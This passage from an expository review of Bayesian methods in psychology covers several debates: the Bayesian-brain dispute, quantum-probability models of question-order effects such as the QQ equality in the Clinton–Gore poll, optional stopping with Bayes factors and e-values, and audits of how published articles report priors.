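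People may draw a few samples from the posterior instead of calculating all of it, which resembles the sampling account of the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a person has to choose between two answers, and the posterior probability of the better one is 0.9. Someone who always chose the better answer would be right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for someone who drew one sample and followed it, and 88% for someone who followed the majority of three samples. If each sample takes effort and little depends on the answer, one may be enough. This would also explain why the spread of students' guesses in the everyday-prediction study resembled the model's posterior.

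People might also get such samples from memory. In a model by Shi and colleagues, a person recalls past cases and gives more weight to those that resemble the present one. The recalled cases serve as the prior and their similarity serves as the likelihood, so the person never has to multiply probabilities. A Bayesian model of this kind looks much like the model with two memories that Mozer and his colleagues had offered as a rival.

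Bowers and Davis would count a theory of the mind as Bayesian only if it claims that the mind stores priors as distributions and multiplies them by likelihoods. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that nobody holds such a theory. If so, both sides accept that people use shortcuts, and they disagree mainly about whether it helps to start from the optimal solution. Hahn thinks it does, because comparing people with an ideal observer can reveal their limits. Vision scientists add known limits, such as noise in the eye, to the ideal observer until its performance matches a person's. Hahn warns, though, that calling people optimal means less with each limit the theorist adds, because a model with every human limit would be a copy of the person.

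### The Bayesian brain

Some neuroscientists make the stronger claim that neurons carry out or approximate Bayesian inference. In one version, called predictive coding, higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower areas, which send back only the errors. Bowers and Davis saw little or no evidence that neurons compute in a Bayesian way. Griffiths and colleagues cited experiments in which neurons took account of each signal's reliability when combining signals from different senses and over time.

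Madhur Mangalam, a biomechanics researcher in Omaha, renewed the criticism in 2025 with *The myth of the Bayesian brain*. He accepts Bayesian models as descriptions of a task or of behaviour, but objects that supporters present them as mechanisms and, when evidence from neurons fails to support this, retreat to saying that the brain only behaves as if it were Bayesian. He calls a metaphor that survives in this way a myth. For example, the brain responds strongly to an unexpected sound in a regular series, and many researchers interpret this as a prediction error signal. But neurons also respond less to a sound they have just processed, which could produce the same result without any prediction.

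Another of Mangalam's examples, a well-known study by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, is weaker. People in the study judged size by sight and touch together, and Mangalam cites it as a case where researchers infer the model's ingredients from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But Ernst and Banks first measured how precisely people judged with each sense alone, and used those measurements to predict their performance with both. If errors have a standard deviation of 3 mm by touch and 4 mm by sight, the best combination has a standard deviation of 2.4 mm, with no parameters left to adjust. The study is good evidence about behaviour, although it doesn't show what the neurons do.

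Mangalam also lists results that would count against the hypothesis. It would be weakened if neurons thought to signal errors responded no differently when an expectation was violated, or if changes in uncertainty had no effect on how strongly they responded. *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science*, a review sympathetic to the theory, derives similar predictions and adds that perception should lean towards the prior when the evidence is ambiguous. Supporters and critics can therefore agree on some experiments that would test the theory.

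They can also agree on what a theorist would have to measure. *Bayesian efficient coding* describes the two ingredients of the hypothesis as a prior over stimuli and an encoding distribution, which gives the probability of each neural response to each stimulus. In principle, researchers can estimate the prior from the environment and the encoding distribution from recordings of neurons, before they look at anyone's judgments. A prior estimated this way would avoid the objection to the prior for slow movement.

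Tests that use behaviour alone are harder to agree on. Mangalam would count lasting departures from Bayes' rule as a refutation, provided that the task fixes all the probabilities and that noise, heuristics and approximation can't explain the errors. The screening problem fixes all the probabilities, but theorists can still attribute people's wrong answers to difficulty with the arithmetic.

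## Whether Bayes' rule fails for quantum systems and survey answers, from 2013

Most critics of Bayesian models of the mind accept the laws of probability and doubt only that people follow them. In 2013 Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer went further and argued that human judgment may follow the rules physicists use to calculate probabilities in quantum mechanics, which differ from the ordinary ones. The standard illustration of the difference is the two-slit experiment, which Gelman and Yao put first in their list of holes in Bayesian statistics.

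### Two slits and a screen

Gelman and Yao describe four versions of the experiment. In each, a source sends photons (particles of light) towards a barrier with two slits, and a screen behind the barrier records where they land.

| Version | Set-up | Pattern on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only slit 1 open | p₁ |
| 2 | Only slit 2 open | p₂ |
| 3 | Both slits open | p₃, which has dark places where no photons land |
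| 4 | Both slits open, with a detector at each | p₄, the average of p₁ and p₂ |

The fourth version works as a statistician would expect. The detectors show that half of the photons pass through each slit. Those that pass through slit 1 form the pattern p₁, and the others form p₂. If y is a position on the screen, then

p₄(y) = ½p₁(y) + ½p₂(y)

In the third version nobody records the slit, and the real pattern, p₃, differs from the one a Bayesian would normally predict. A Bayesian would treat the slit as an unknown fact, give each slit a probability of one half, and average p₁ and p₂, which leads to the same formula. Suppose that p₁ and p₂ both have a height of 0.10 at a place where p₃ is dark. Any weighted average of the two heights is 0.10, but the true height is zero. So no joint distribution of slit and position can have p₃ as its overall pattern and p₁ and p₂ as the patterns for the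 separate slits.

In quantum theory, each slit contributes a wave, and physicists add the waves before squaring the result to get a probability. This gives

p₃(y) = ½p₁(y) + ½p₂(y) + √(p₁(y) × p₂(y)) × cos τ

where τ is the difference in phase between the two waves at y. Wherever p₁ and p₂ are both 0.10, p₃ can be anything from 0 to 0.20.

Gelman and Yao describe two ways to keep using Bayesian inference here. One is to make the probabilities depend on the set-up, including which slits are open and where any detectors are. Each set-up then has its own distribution, and the one for two open slits without detectors (p₃) no longer has to be an average of the two single-slit distributions. Bayes' rule also works as usual for inferring the set-up. Suppose both slits are open and the detectors are equally likely to be on or off. If a photon lands where p₃ is 0.20 and p₄, the distribution with detectors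 on, is 0.10, the probability that the detectors are off rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

The other way is to put the quantum calculation into the likelihood. The analyst gives the two slits unknown shares, θ₁ and θ₂, which add up to 1, and calculates the probability of each position by adding the waves in those proportions. The shares can then have a prior and a posterior like any other parameters.

The mistake is to assume that each photon goes through one unknown slit and that the single-slit patterns still apply when both slits are open. Bayes' rule itself holds, because it doesn't imply that probabilities from one experiment carry over to another. Gelman and Yao still regard this as a hole in Bayesian statistics, since statisticians routinely assume a joint distribution for all quantities, observed or not. They wonder whether models like the one for two slits would be useful in psychometrics,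 where asking one question can affect the answer to the next, but say they "have no idea."

### Clinton, Gore and the order of questions

The main example in Wang and Busemeyer's *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (2013) is a Gallup poll from September 1997. Gallup asked 1,002 Americans separately whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first. When each question came first, 50% said yes about Clinton and 68% about Gore. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

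The next table covers only the people who answered yes or no to both questions, so its totals differ slightly from those figures.

| Whom people called honest | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |

The Gore question resembles the detectors at the slits. Without it, 53% of people said they trusted Clinton, compared with 59% when a pollster had just asked about Gore. If people simply reported fixed opinions, the two proportions would be the same.

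Some supporters of quantum models conclude that ordinary probability doesn't allow such effects. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* (2023) makes this claim literally, based on the fact that "A and B" is the same event as "B and A". Bayes' rule follows from that fact, so if the claim were right, the rule would fail for opinion polls.

### The quantum model and the QQ equality

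Wang and Busemeyer represent a person's state of belief as an arrow of length 1. Two perpendicular lines represent the answers yes and no to the Clinton question, and another perpendicular pair, tilted relative to the first, represents the answers to the Gore question. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line for that answer. Once the person has answered, the arrow moves onto the line for the answer they gave.

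In their illustration, the arrow starts 33° from "yes" for Clinton and 12° from "yes" for Gore, and the two "yes" lines are 45° apart. The probability of a yes to the first question is 0.70 if it is about Clinton and 0.96 if it is about Gore. After either answer, the arrow is 45° from both answers to the second question, so the probability of a yes to that question is 0.50. The gap between the two men disappears when each is asked about second, which exaggerates what happened in the poll.

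This simple picture can't be quite right. The angle between the two "yes" lines is the same in both directions, so people who have just said yes to Clinton should say yes to Gore as often as people who have just said yes to Gore say yes to Clinton. In the poll, the figures were 92% and 74% respectively. The full model avoids this problem by allowing more dimensions, so an answer can be a plane or a larger space instead of a line.

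With any number of dimensions, the model still predicts what Wang and Busemeyer call the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". The proportion of people who give different answers to the two questions should be the same in both orders:

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

To see why, let A and B stand for the operations that project the arrow onto "yes" for each question. Projecting twice onto the same space changes nothing, so AA = A, but AB and BA can differ. When A comes first, the operation that determines the probability of two matching answers is

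ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Matching answers are therefore equally probable in both orders, and so are different ones.

In the Clinton–Gore poll, about 22% of people gave different answers to the two questions in each order, and the figures for the two orders were only 0.3 percentage points apart. Wang and Busemeyer found no significant departure from the equality in five of their six data sets. Two of those five were their own laboratory experiments, which had just over 220 people each and were too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points.

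The exception was a poll about whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. In one order 34% gave different answers, and in the other 19% did. Interviewers had described each player's offence just before asking about him, but the model assumes that only the previous question changes a person's state of belief. This is a fair explanation of the exception, because the proof depends on that assumption.

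Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, later tested the equality on a much larger scale, using 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and two laboratory experiments. They reported strong support for it. The result is impressive because the model has no parameters that could be adjusted to make the equality hold. *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor comprehension* (2023) reports a similar pattern in 949 responses to questions about metaphors.

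### Making the order part of the event

Psychologists can keep ordinary probability in the same way as Gelman and Yao, by making the probabilities depend on the order of the questions. Dzhafarov and Kon argue in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* that the supposed contradiction comes from giving two different events the same name. "Yes to Clinton at time 1 and yes to Gore at time 2" and "yes to Gore at time 1 and yes to Clinton at time 2" are different events, so they can have different probabilities.

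They give the example of two questions, "Is this the first question I am asking?" and "Is this the second question I am asking?" The right answers are both yes in that order and both no in the reverse order. The order changes every answer, but nobody would conclude that the laws of probability had failed. These answers even satisfy the QQ equality, because nobody gives one yes and one no in either order.

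Wang and Busemeyer accept that a Bayesian can condition on the order of the questions. They object that this only describes the results after the fact, since it would fit any percentages, including ones that violate the equality. Dzhafarov and Kon agree that ordinary probability can't predict the equality, but they don't consider this a defect, since probability theory doesn't predict that a die is fair either. They regard the quantum model as a special theory that supplies the missing numbers.

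Dzhafarov and Kon are right that order effects in surveys don't refute Bayes' rule. Order effects refute the assumption that people simply report fixed opinions, which Bayes' rule doesn't require. But their argument doesn't explain why the equality holds in so many surveys.

### Classical models with the same equality

Wang and colleagues had challenged others to use ordinary probability to explain the equality. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* with a class of models in which people sometimes repeat their first answer.

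A simple model of this kind shows how repetition can produce the equality. Suppose that 47% of people trust both men, 5% trust only Clinton, 28% trust only Gore and 20% trust neither. One person in three answers the second question by repeating their first answer, whatever they think. People give two different answers only if they trust just one of the men and don't repeat themselves, so the share who do is two thirds of 33%, or 22%, in both orders. But someone who trusts only Gore and repeats their first answer will say yes twice if the Gore question comes first and no twice if it comes second.

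| Whom people call honest in the model | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Only Gore | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 29.3% | 21.7% |

Every figure is within 1.3 percentage points of the poll. The match is close partly because the starting numbers were chosen to fit, but this model satisfies the QQ equality with any choice of numbers.

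Repetition alone can't explain every survey, because it only pulls the rate for the second question towards the rate for the first. In a 1996 poll about racial hostility, the proportion who said that many or almost all white people dislike black people rose from 42% to 54% when that question came second. The proportion who said that many or almost all black people dislike white people also rose, from 46% to 56%. Still, Kellen and his colleagues report that their models account for the whole set of surveys about as well as the quantum model does. They also object that Wang and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, as if all respondents had the same probabilities. Pooling can lead researchers to reject some of the classical models even when those models are true.

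Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (2018), offer a different explanation by extending their theory that people judge probabilities by counting remembered examples and sometimes misread them. They suggest that examples a person has just counted for one question are more likely to come to mind for the next, and show that the QQ equality then holds on average. Their model also predicts the direction of the order effect, which the quantum model does not. If people who answer yes to one question tend to answer yes to the other, asking either question first should raise the rate of yes answers to the other.

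Costello and Watts tested this on the 72 data sets from Wang and colleagues. The order effects had a correlation of 0.41 with a measure of how closely the two answers were related, and of 0.71 in the 17 surveys with the largest effects. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the rate for the same question when it came first, and chance errors in that rate would produce some correlation anyway. The Clinton–Gore poll also contradicts the prediction. Most people who trusted one man trusted the other, so both rates should have risen when asked second, but Gore's fell from 76% to 67%.

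They have better evidence from experiments in which people estimated probabilities. The probability of cold and rainy weather plus the probability of cold and dry weather should equal the probability of cold weather. In one group's estimates for several pairs of weather events, sums like this were too high by 0.25 on average. The matching sums for the other event in each pair, such as rain, were too high by 0.24. The noise model predicts equal excesses, whereas the quantum model predicts that at least one of the two is zero.

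The noise model implies that average estimates should show the conjunction fallacy only when the conjunction's probability is below 0.5, but James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood found the fallacy when it was above 0.5. Costello and Watts reply that their prediction was about questions without order effects.

### Asking the first question again

In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, a pollster asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. Someone who first said yes to Clinton has only an even chance of saying yes again, because answering the Gore question has moved the arrow that represents their state of mind. Most people would probably repeat their first answer. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) argues that standard quantum theory can't allow both order effects and people who always repeat their earlier answer.

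Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested the quantum theory's prediction that an intervening question makes the answer to a repeated question uncertain. They used 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and reported that the results supported the theory. People might also change an answer because they were undecided or careless, so a change doesn't by itself favour the quantum explanation.

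The disagreement has continued. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, a 2025 review, still describes exact repetition as typical. Some theorists now use a more general theory of quantum measurement to account for both repetition and order effects. This may solve the problem, but a more general theory permits more patterns of answers, and the original model was attractive because it permitted so few.

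### A description or a standard

The quantum model can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose the arrow for someone who has read about Linda is 20° from the "feminist" line and 80° from the "bank teller" line, and the lines are 60° apart. The probability of "bank teller" is the squared cosine of 80°, or 0.03. If the person considers "feminist" first, its probability is 0.88 and the probability of then moving to "bank teller" is 0.25. The probability of the conjunction is the product, 0.22, which is higher than the probability of "bank teller" alone.

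Supporters count this as a success for the model as a description of how people think, although some psychologists dispute how well it fits the data. Pothos and Busemeyer also asked whether such judgments might be rational. Hahn replies that a theory that permits the conjunction fallacy also permits accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and that a dislike of risk might explain accepting those bets but wouldn't justify it.

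Physicists who use quantum probabilities don't face this loss. Quantum probabilities for measurements made in one fixed order obey the ordinary laws, and a bet on the experiment with detectors is a different bet from one without them. But Linda's job doesn't depend on whether someone thinks about her politics first. A bet on it pays the same either way, so its price shouldn't depend on the order of a person's thoughts.

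Opinions are a harder case, because a person may have no settled view of Clinton until someone asks, and thinking about Gore may give them a good reason to judge Clinton differently. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) goes further and describes order effects in general as "not biases to be corrected away", citing the QQ equality. The equality can't support that conclusion, because it describes how answers change, not whether they should. It also holds when people merely repeat their first answer, so it isn't specific to quantum models.

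The difference between describing a judgment and justifying it matters in court. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), Wojciechowski, White and colleagues studied how legal judgments depend on the order of information, and on whether people have to state a judgment or only observe the information. Whether a defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on which witness spoke first. If the order itself carries no information, a juror who updates by Bayes' rule will reach the same probability of guilt either way. A quantum model might accurately predict how real jurors depart from this, but its accuracy wouldn't justify a conviction that depended on the order of the witnesses.

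## Whether data collection may stop at any time, from 2014

In 1963, in the article that introduced stable estimation, Edwards, Lindman and Savage told psychologists that a Bayesian can ignore why an experiment ended, so a researcher could collect data until they had proved their point or run out of time, money or patience. The claim became disputed in psychology around 2014, when several groups tested it with simulations and drew opposite conclusions.

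### Peeking at a p-value

Optional stopping means deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far. The psychologist with 60 right answers in 100 has a p-value of 0.057. If the participant then gets 12 of another 20 trials right, the p-value falls below 0.04, so the psychologist may be tempted to run them. *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* (Sanborn and Hills, 2014) cites a survey in which 58% of researchers admitted collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant.

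If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value keeps fluctuating as data come in, so each additional test is another chance for it to fall below 0.05. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the effect in 1969 for a researcher who tests after every batch of data and stops at the first significant result.

| Number of looks | Chance of rejecting a true null |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
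| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| No limit | 100% |

### Why the stopping rule cancels

A p-value can depend on the stopping plan even if nobody peeks at the data. Suppose the psychologist had planned to stop at the fortieth wrong answer, and it came on trial 100. The data are still 60 right and 40 wrong, but the results that count as more extreme are now those in which the fortieth wrong answer comes later. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.044 instead of 0.057, so the same answers are now significant.

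The likelihoods change too, but they all change by the same factor.

| True rate θ | Plan to run 100 trials | Plan to stop at the 40th wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0108 | 0.0043 |
| 0.60 | 0.0812 | 0.0325 |
| 0.70 | 0.0085 | 0.0034 |
| Average under the flat prior | 0.0099 | 0.0040 |

Under the second plan the last answer has to be wrong, as it is in 40% of the possible orders of 60 right and 40 wrong answers. Every likelihood is therefore 0.4 times as large as before, and so is their average. The posterior is still Beta(61, 41), and the Bayes factor is unchanged.

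*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* sets out the general argument. The probability of observing some data and then stopping is the likelihood, P(data | θ), times a factor c for the decisions to continue at each earlier point and to stop at this one. The researcher makes those decisions by looking at the data, without knowing θ, so c is the same for every θ. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | data, stopped) = c × P(data | θ) × P(θ) / (c × P(data)) = P(θ | data)

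The Bayesian claim that data collection may stop at any time follows from the likelihood principle. Under this principle, the likelihood contains all the evidence the data provide about a parameter θ, and constant factors in the likelihood don't matter. Frequentists reject the principle because error rates also depend on results that nobody observed.

The factor cancels only if the decision to stop reveals nothing beyond the data. Edwards and his co-authors imagined a researcher counting the lions that drink at a watering hole. Lions chase him away before he sees any drink. He has recorded no lions, but being chased away by them is good evidence that there are some.

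Armitage had already agreed in 1959 that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but he felt that this counted against them. He said so at Savage's London lecture, in the discussion that Savage and colleagues printed. He was thinking of someone who deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis.

The freedom to stop is useful, though. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* describes a memory researcher who plans to test 40 children with severe epilepsy, using electrodes inside the skull, but has compelling results after 20. Testing the other 20 would inconvenience them for little benefit.

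### A limit on misleading results

Edwards, Lindman and Savage answered Armitage's worry. They wrote that if a hypothesis is true, a researcher who tries to push its posterior probability down to 0.01 will fail 99 times out of 100, however much data they collect.

To see why, suppose the alternative hypothesis is that the participant's true rate is 0.6. Each right answer multiplies BF10 by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the participant is guessing, the two are equally likely, so on average the Bayes factor stays the same. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler had more than one chance in ten of reaching $10, a plan to stop there would be worth more than $1 on average, and no plan can make fair bets profitable. In general, when the null is a single exact hypothesis,

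P(BF10 ever reaches k, if the null is true) ≤ 1/k

At most 10% of guessers will ever produce a Bayes factor of 10 against guessing, even if the psychologist checks after every trial and never gives up. In this example the proportion is between 8% and 10%, because the Bayes factor is between 10 and 12 when it first reaches 10. A psychologist who instead waits for a p-value below 0.05 will eventually get one from every guesser. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) derives the 10% bound from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

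Psychologists use such limits in practice. *A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)*, a test of whether people unconsciously avoid unpleasant future events, collected data until the Bayes factor reached 10 for or against the effect. *A Tutorial on Conducting and Interpreting a Bayesian Independent T‐Test*, from 2025, suggests the same limits.

The bound doesn't protect a Bayesian who only estimates. With a flat prior and no spike at 0.5, the credible interval excludes 0.5 at about the point when the p-value falls below 0.05. A psychologist who stops as soon as this happens will wrongly rule out guessing about as often as in Armitage's table. A strict Bayesian can reply that the flat prior had already given exact guessing a probability of zero. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a psychologist who thinks some participants are guessing.

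### Two sets of simulations

Erica Yu and colleagues showed experimentally that professional researchers stop collecting data when it suits them. They then simulated how such habits affect Bayes factors, found that the distributions became irregular, and concluded that the resulting Bayes factors "are not interpretable".

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, replied that the critics had checked the wrong thing. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect size of 0.4, each with ten observations. He selected those in which the data favoured the null by about 3.5 to 1. Of these, 3,072 came from the null and 858 from the alternative, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, so the odds calculated from the data were about right.

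Rouder next let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. The odds now clustered around 10 to 1 but were still accurate. They remained accurate when he drew the effect sizes from a normal distribution, and when the simulated researcher stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. Under this last rule, 11.5% of the experiments with no effect reached significance.

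A small example shows how Rouder and his opponents could both be right. In it, 1,000 coins land heads 75% of the time and another 1,000 land heads 25% of the time. The Bayes factor in favour of the first kind is 3^(heads − tails). One researcher flips each coin ten times. Another, who hopes to find coins that favour heads, stops flipping a coin when it has two more heads than tails, which gives a Bayes factor of 9, or after ten flips if that hasn't happened.

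| Result | Coins with 75% heads | Coins with 25% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten flips, Bayes factor exactly 9 | 146 | 16 |
| Always ten flips, Bayes factor 9 or more | 922 | 20 |
| Stopping early, Bayes factor exactly 9 | 953 | 106 |

Rouder's point is that when the Bayes factor is exactly 9, about nine coins in ten favour heads, whichever researcher flipped them. He takes a given result and asks how often each hypothesis was true. His opponents ask how often each result occurs under a given hypothesis. Among the coins that favour tails, the share that produce misleading evidence of at least 9 to 1 rises from 2% to 11%, which is the kind of change that worried Yu, Sanborn and Hills.

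Sanborn and Hills were concerned about the 1/k bound and never claimed that optional stopping makes Bayes factors incorrect. The bound, they argued, holds only if one of the hypotheses is exactly true and that hypothesis is not spread over many values. If every coin in the example were fair, a researcher who wanted evidence for heads would have an even chance of getting odds of 27 to 1 within 20 flips, as would one who wanted evidence for tails. They also simulated a comparison of two theories of forgetting, with the truth halfway between them. By choosing when to stop, a researcher could get odds of 100 to 1 for either theory more than half the time, with no more than 200 participants.

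Rouder replied that posterior odds between two badly wrong models contain no useful information under any stopping rule. This is true, but a researcher may not know that the models are wrong, and optional stopping makes it easier to get impressive odds from them. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* sides with Rouder and gives five reasons why the decision to stop shouldn't affect how people update their beliefs. Rouder acknowledges, though, that when there is no effect, a researcher who compares a positive effect with a negative one can always reach odds of 10 to 1 by collecting enough data. In a test against an exact null, the 1/k bound limits the chance of reaching those odds to one in ten.

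Tests against an exact null have a different weakness, because small effects can look like no effect. Sanborn and Hills simulated a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and tested exact fairness against an alternative with a flat prior on the probability of heads. With up to 200 flips, a researcher hoping for strong evidence that the coin was fair was more likely to get it than one hoping for strong evidence that it was biased. The bound doesn't apply here because it limits false evidence against a true null, and this null is false.

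Both groups of critics answered together in *Reply to Rouder (2014)* (Sanborn, Hills and colleagues, 2014). They conceded that it was "clearly an overstatement" to say that Bayes factors were not interpretable. But they argued that if journals treated optional stopping as safe, researchers would look for the situations in which convincing Bayes factors are easiest to produce, and later studies would refute many of their articles. This is a reasonable concern for an editor setting rules for a whole journal, but Rouder's answer is more useful to a reader with a single data set, provided the prior is believable.

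### Priors that nobody believes

Rouder's simulations drew the true effects from the same prior that he used to calculate the Bayes factors. The statisticians Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald objected that this makes sense only if researchers believe the prior, and that psychologists mostly use default priors, which they choose by convention. De Heide and Grünwald circulated the argument in 2017 and published it in 2021.

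They repeated Rouder's check with the default t-test, but used one fixed effect of 0.3 standard deviations instead of drawing effects from the Cauchy prior. With a planned sample size, the posterior odds were slightly inaccurate. With optional stopping, the odds clearly exaggerated the evidence when an experiment stopped early.

The experiment with the discs shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all participants guess and the rest have a true rate of 0.55, but the psychologist uses a flat prior for the second group. After 100 planned trials, 65 right answers give a BF10 of 11.5, close to the correct odds of 12.3 to 1, so the flat prior causes only a small error. But a psychologist who stops when the Bayes factor passes 10 will stop after seven trials if a participant gets them all right. The flat prior then gives odds of 16 to 1 against guessing, while the correct odds are only 1.9 to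 1.

Rouder and Julia Haaf defended the original interpretation in 2019. Rouder had complained in 2014 that critics judge Bayesian updating by what happens under one hypothetical truth, and that complaint applies here too. A Bayes factor with a flat prior compares guessing with a whole range of rates, so it needn't be accurate for 0.55 alone. Jorge Tendeiro and colleagues later proved what Rouder had simulated, for the same two tests, both with a fixed sample and after one extra round of data collection. Their proof also assumes that the effects are drawn from the prior, so it confirms Rouder's result but doesn't answer the objection.

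The prior is at fault in the example, since someone who had planned only seven trials would get the same wrong odds. But optional stopping selects the lucky early runs in which the prior distorts the odds most. Psychologists who use default priors should therefore be more careful about stopping early than the "no problem" in Rouder's title would suggest. A minimum sample size would prevent the worst cases, as would a prior concentrated on plausible effects.

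De Heide and Grünwald also tested whether people believe such priors. Beta(½, ½), a common default for a rate, makes a rate within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as one within 0.01 of one half. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the rate is that close to 0 or 1 and loses a dollar if it is that close to one half. They offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most refused.

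Some default priors also depend on the design of the study. P(θ) then changes with the plan, so the proof that the stopping rule cancels doesn't apply. Beta(½, ½) is one of these priors, as Bernardo acknowledged. If the plan is to stop at the fortieth wrong answer, the rule that produces Beta(½, ½) instead gives a prior with infinite area under its curve, which can't be used to calculate a Bayes factor.

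A popular default prior for regression has a similar problem, because its width depends on the values of the predictor. In de Heide and Grünwald's example, a researcher gives fertiliser to 20 pots of wheat, plans to reach 40, and looks at the results after 23. The prior for 23 pots differs from the one for 40, and the method does not determine which to use. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, which the two wrote with Allard Hendriksen, traces much of the dispute to authors who mean different things by the claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping.

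### Tests built for optional stopping

De Heide and Grünwald recommend e-values to researchers who want to stop early and still control their error rate. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), if the null is true and a researcher updates the e-value with each observation so that it remains a fair or losing bet, the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c, whatever the stopping rule. A researcher who wants an error rate of at most 5% can therefore stop and reject the null as soon as the e-value reaches 20.

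*No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) gives the example of a casino that suspects a roulette player of cheating. An honest player who bets on a colour wins with probability 18/37. The casino starts with 1 and, after each spin, multiplies by

1 + λ(X − 18/37)

where X is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at 0.4, a win multiplies the total by about 1.21 and a loss by about 0.81, which average to 1 if the player is honest. Replacing 18/37 with ½ gives multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the same as for the Bayes factor that compared a rate of 0.6 with guessing.

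This match follows from a general result explained in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026). Every Bayes factor is an e-value when the null is a single exact hypothesis, but most are not when the null covers many possibilities. For example, a psychologist might test whether people see the discs equally well in a dim room and a bright one, without specifying how well. The Bayes factor then needs a prior for the rate at which people see the discs, which is the same in both rooms under the null. The average Bayes factor may be 1 over the whole prior but above 1 for some rates, and for those rates the bound can fail. De Heide and Grünwald report that the default Bayes factor for such comparisons fails in this way, while the default t-test keeps the guarantee because of the special prior it uses for the unknown standard deviation.

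*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that researchers can also multiply e-values from independent studies, and that the product keeps its guarantee of limiting errors. Rouder and Morey had objected to multiplying Bem's Bayes factors because doing so ignores what earlier experiments revealed about the size of the effect. Their objection concerns how well the product measures the strength of the evidence, and a product that measures it badly can still limit errors.

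*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* adds that a test that permits stopping at any time loses some power, the chance of detecting a real effect. In 100 planned trials, 61 right answers are enough for a p-value below 0.05. An e-value based on the flat prior reaches 20 only with 66 right answers, and even with the best possible alternative it would take 63. The psychologist may recover some of this loss by stopping early when a participant does very well.

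An e-value also doesn't give the probability that a hypothesis is true. Its designer may choose weights on the alternative that make the e-value grow quickly, without believing those weights. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) accepts that a Bayes factor keeps a clear meaning under optional stopping if its prior reflects trustworthy knowledge, although the Bayes factor doesn't in general control the error rate. A psychologist who has such a prior for the discs can stop at any time and report the odds. One who used a program's default prior has better grounds for reporting an error rate, and should check that the test guarantees it.

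## How psychologists use Bayesian methods in print, from 2017

Readers can tell a trusted prior from a program's default only if authors report which one they used. Audits of published articles began in 2017 and found that about three in ten never mentioned the prior.

### Twenty-five years of articles

*A Systematic Review of Bayesian Articles in Psychology*, by van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues (2017), classified 1,579 articles published between 1990 and 2015. One researcher read and classified each article, and a second checked the result. About 40% concerned Bayesian models of the mind, and another 506 articles were tutorials, simulations or technical papers. Only 167 used a Bayesian version of a standard statistical model to answer a research question about people, and the first two appeared in 2000.

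Psychologists seldom gave philosophical reasons for choosing Bayesian methods in these 167 articles. In 27.5% of the articles, they said that other methods could not fit their model, or fitted it slowly or badly. In only 12.6% did they mention the chance to use prior knowledge, which Lindley and Savage had considered the whole point.

| What the article left out | Share of the 167 articles |
|---|---|
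| Any mention of the prior | 31% |
| Enough detail to reproduce a prior it did mention | 24% |
| Any sign that the calculation had converged | 43% |
| The software | 22% |
| A check of how the results change under other priors | 84% |

Convergence matters because most models have no posterior with a simple formula, like Beta(61, 41). The program instead draws a long chain of random values, and the early ones depend on where the chain started. The values don't represent the posterior until that dependence fades. If an article doesn't report a check for convergence, readers have to trust that someone made one.

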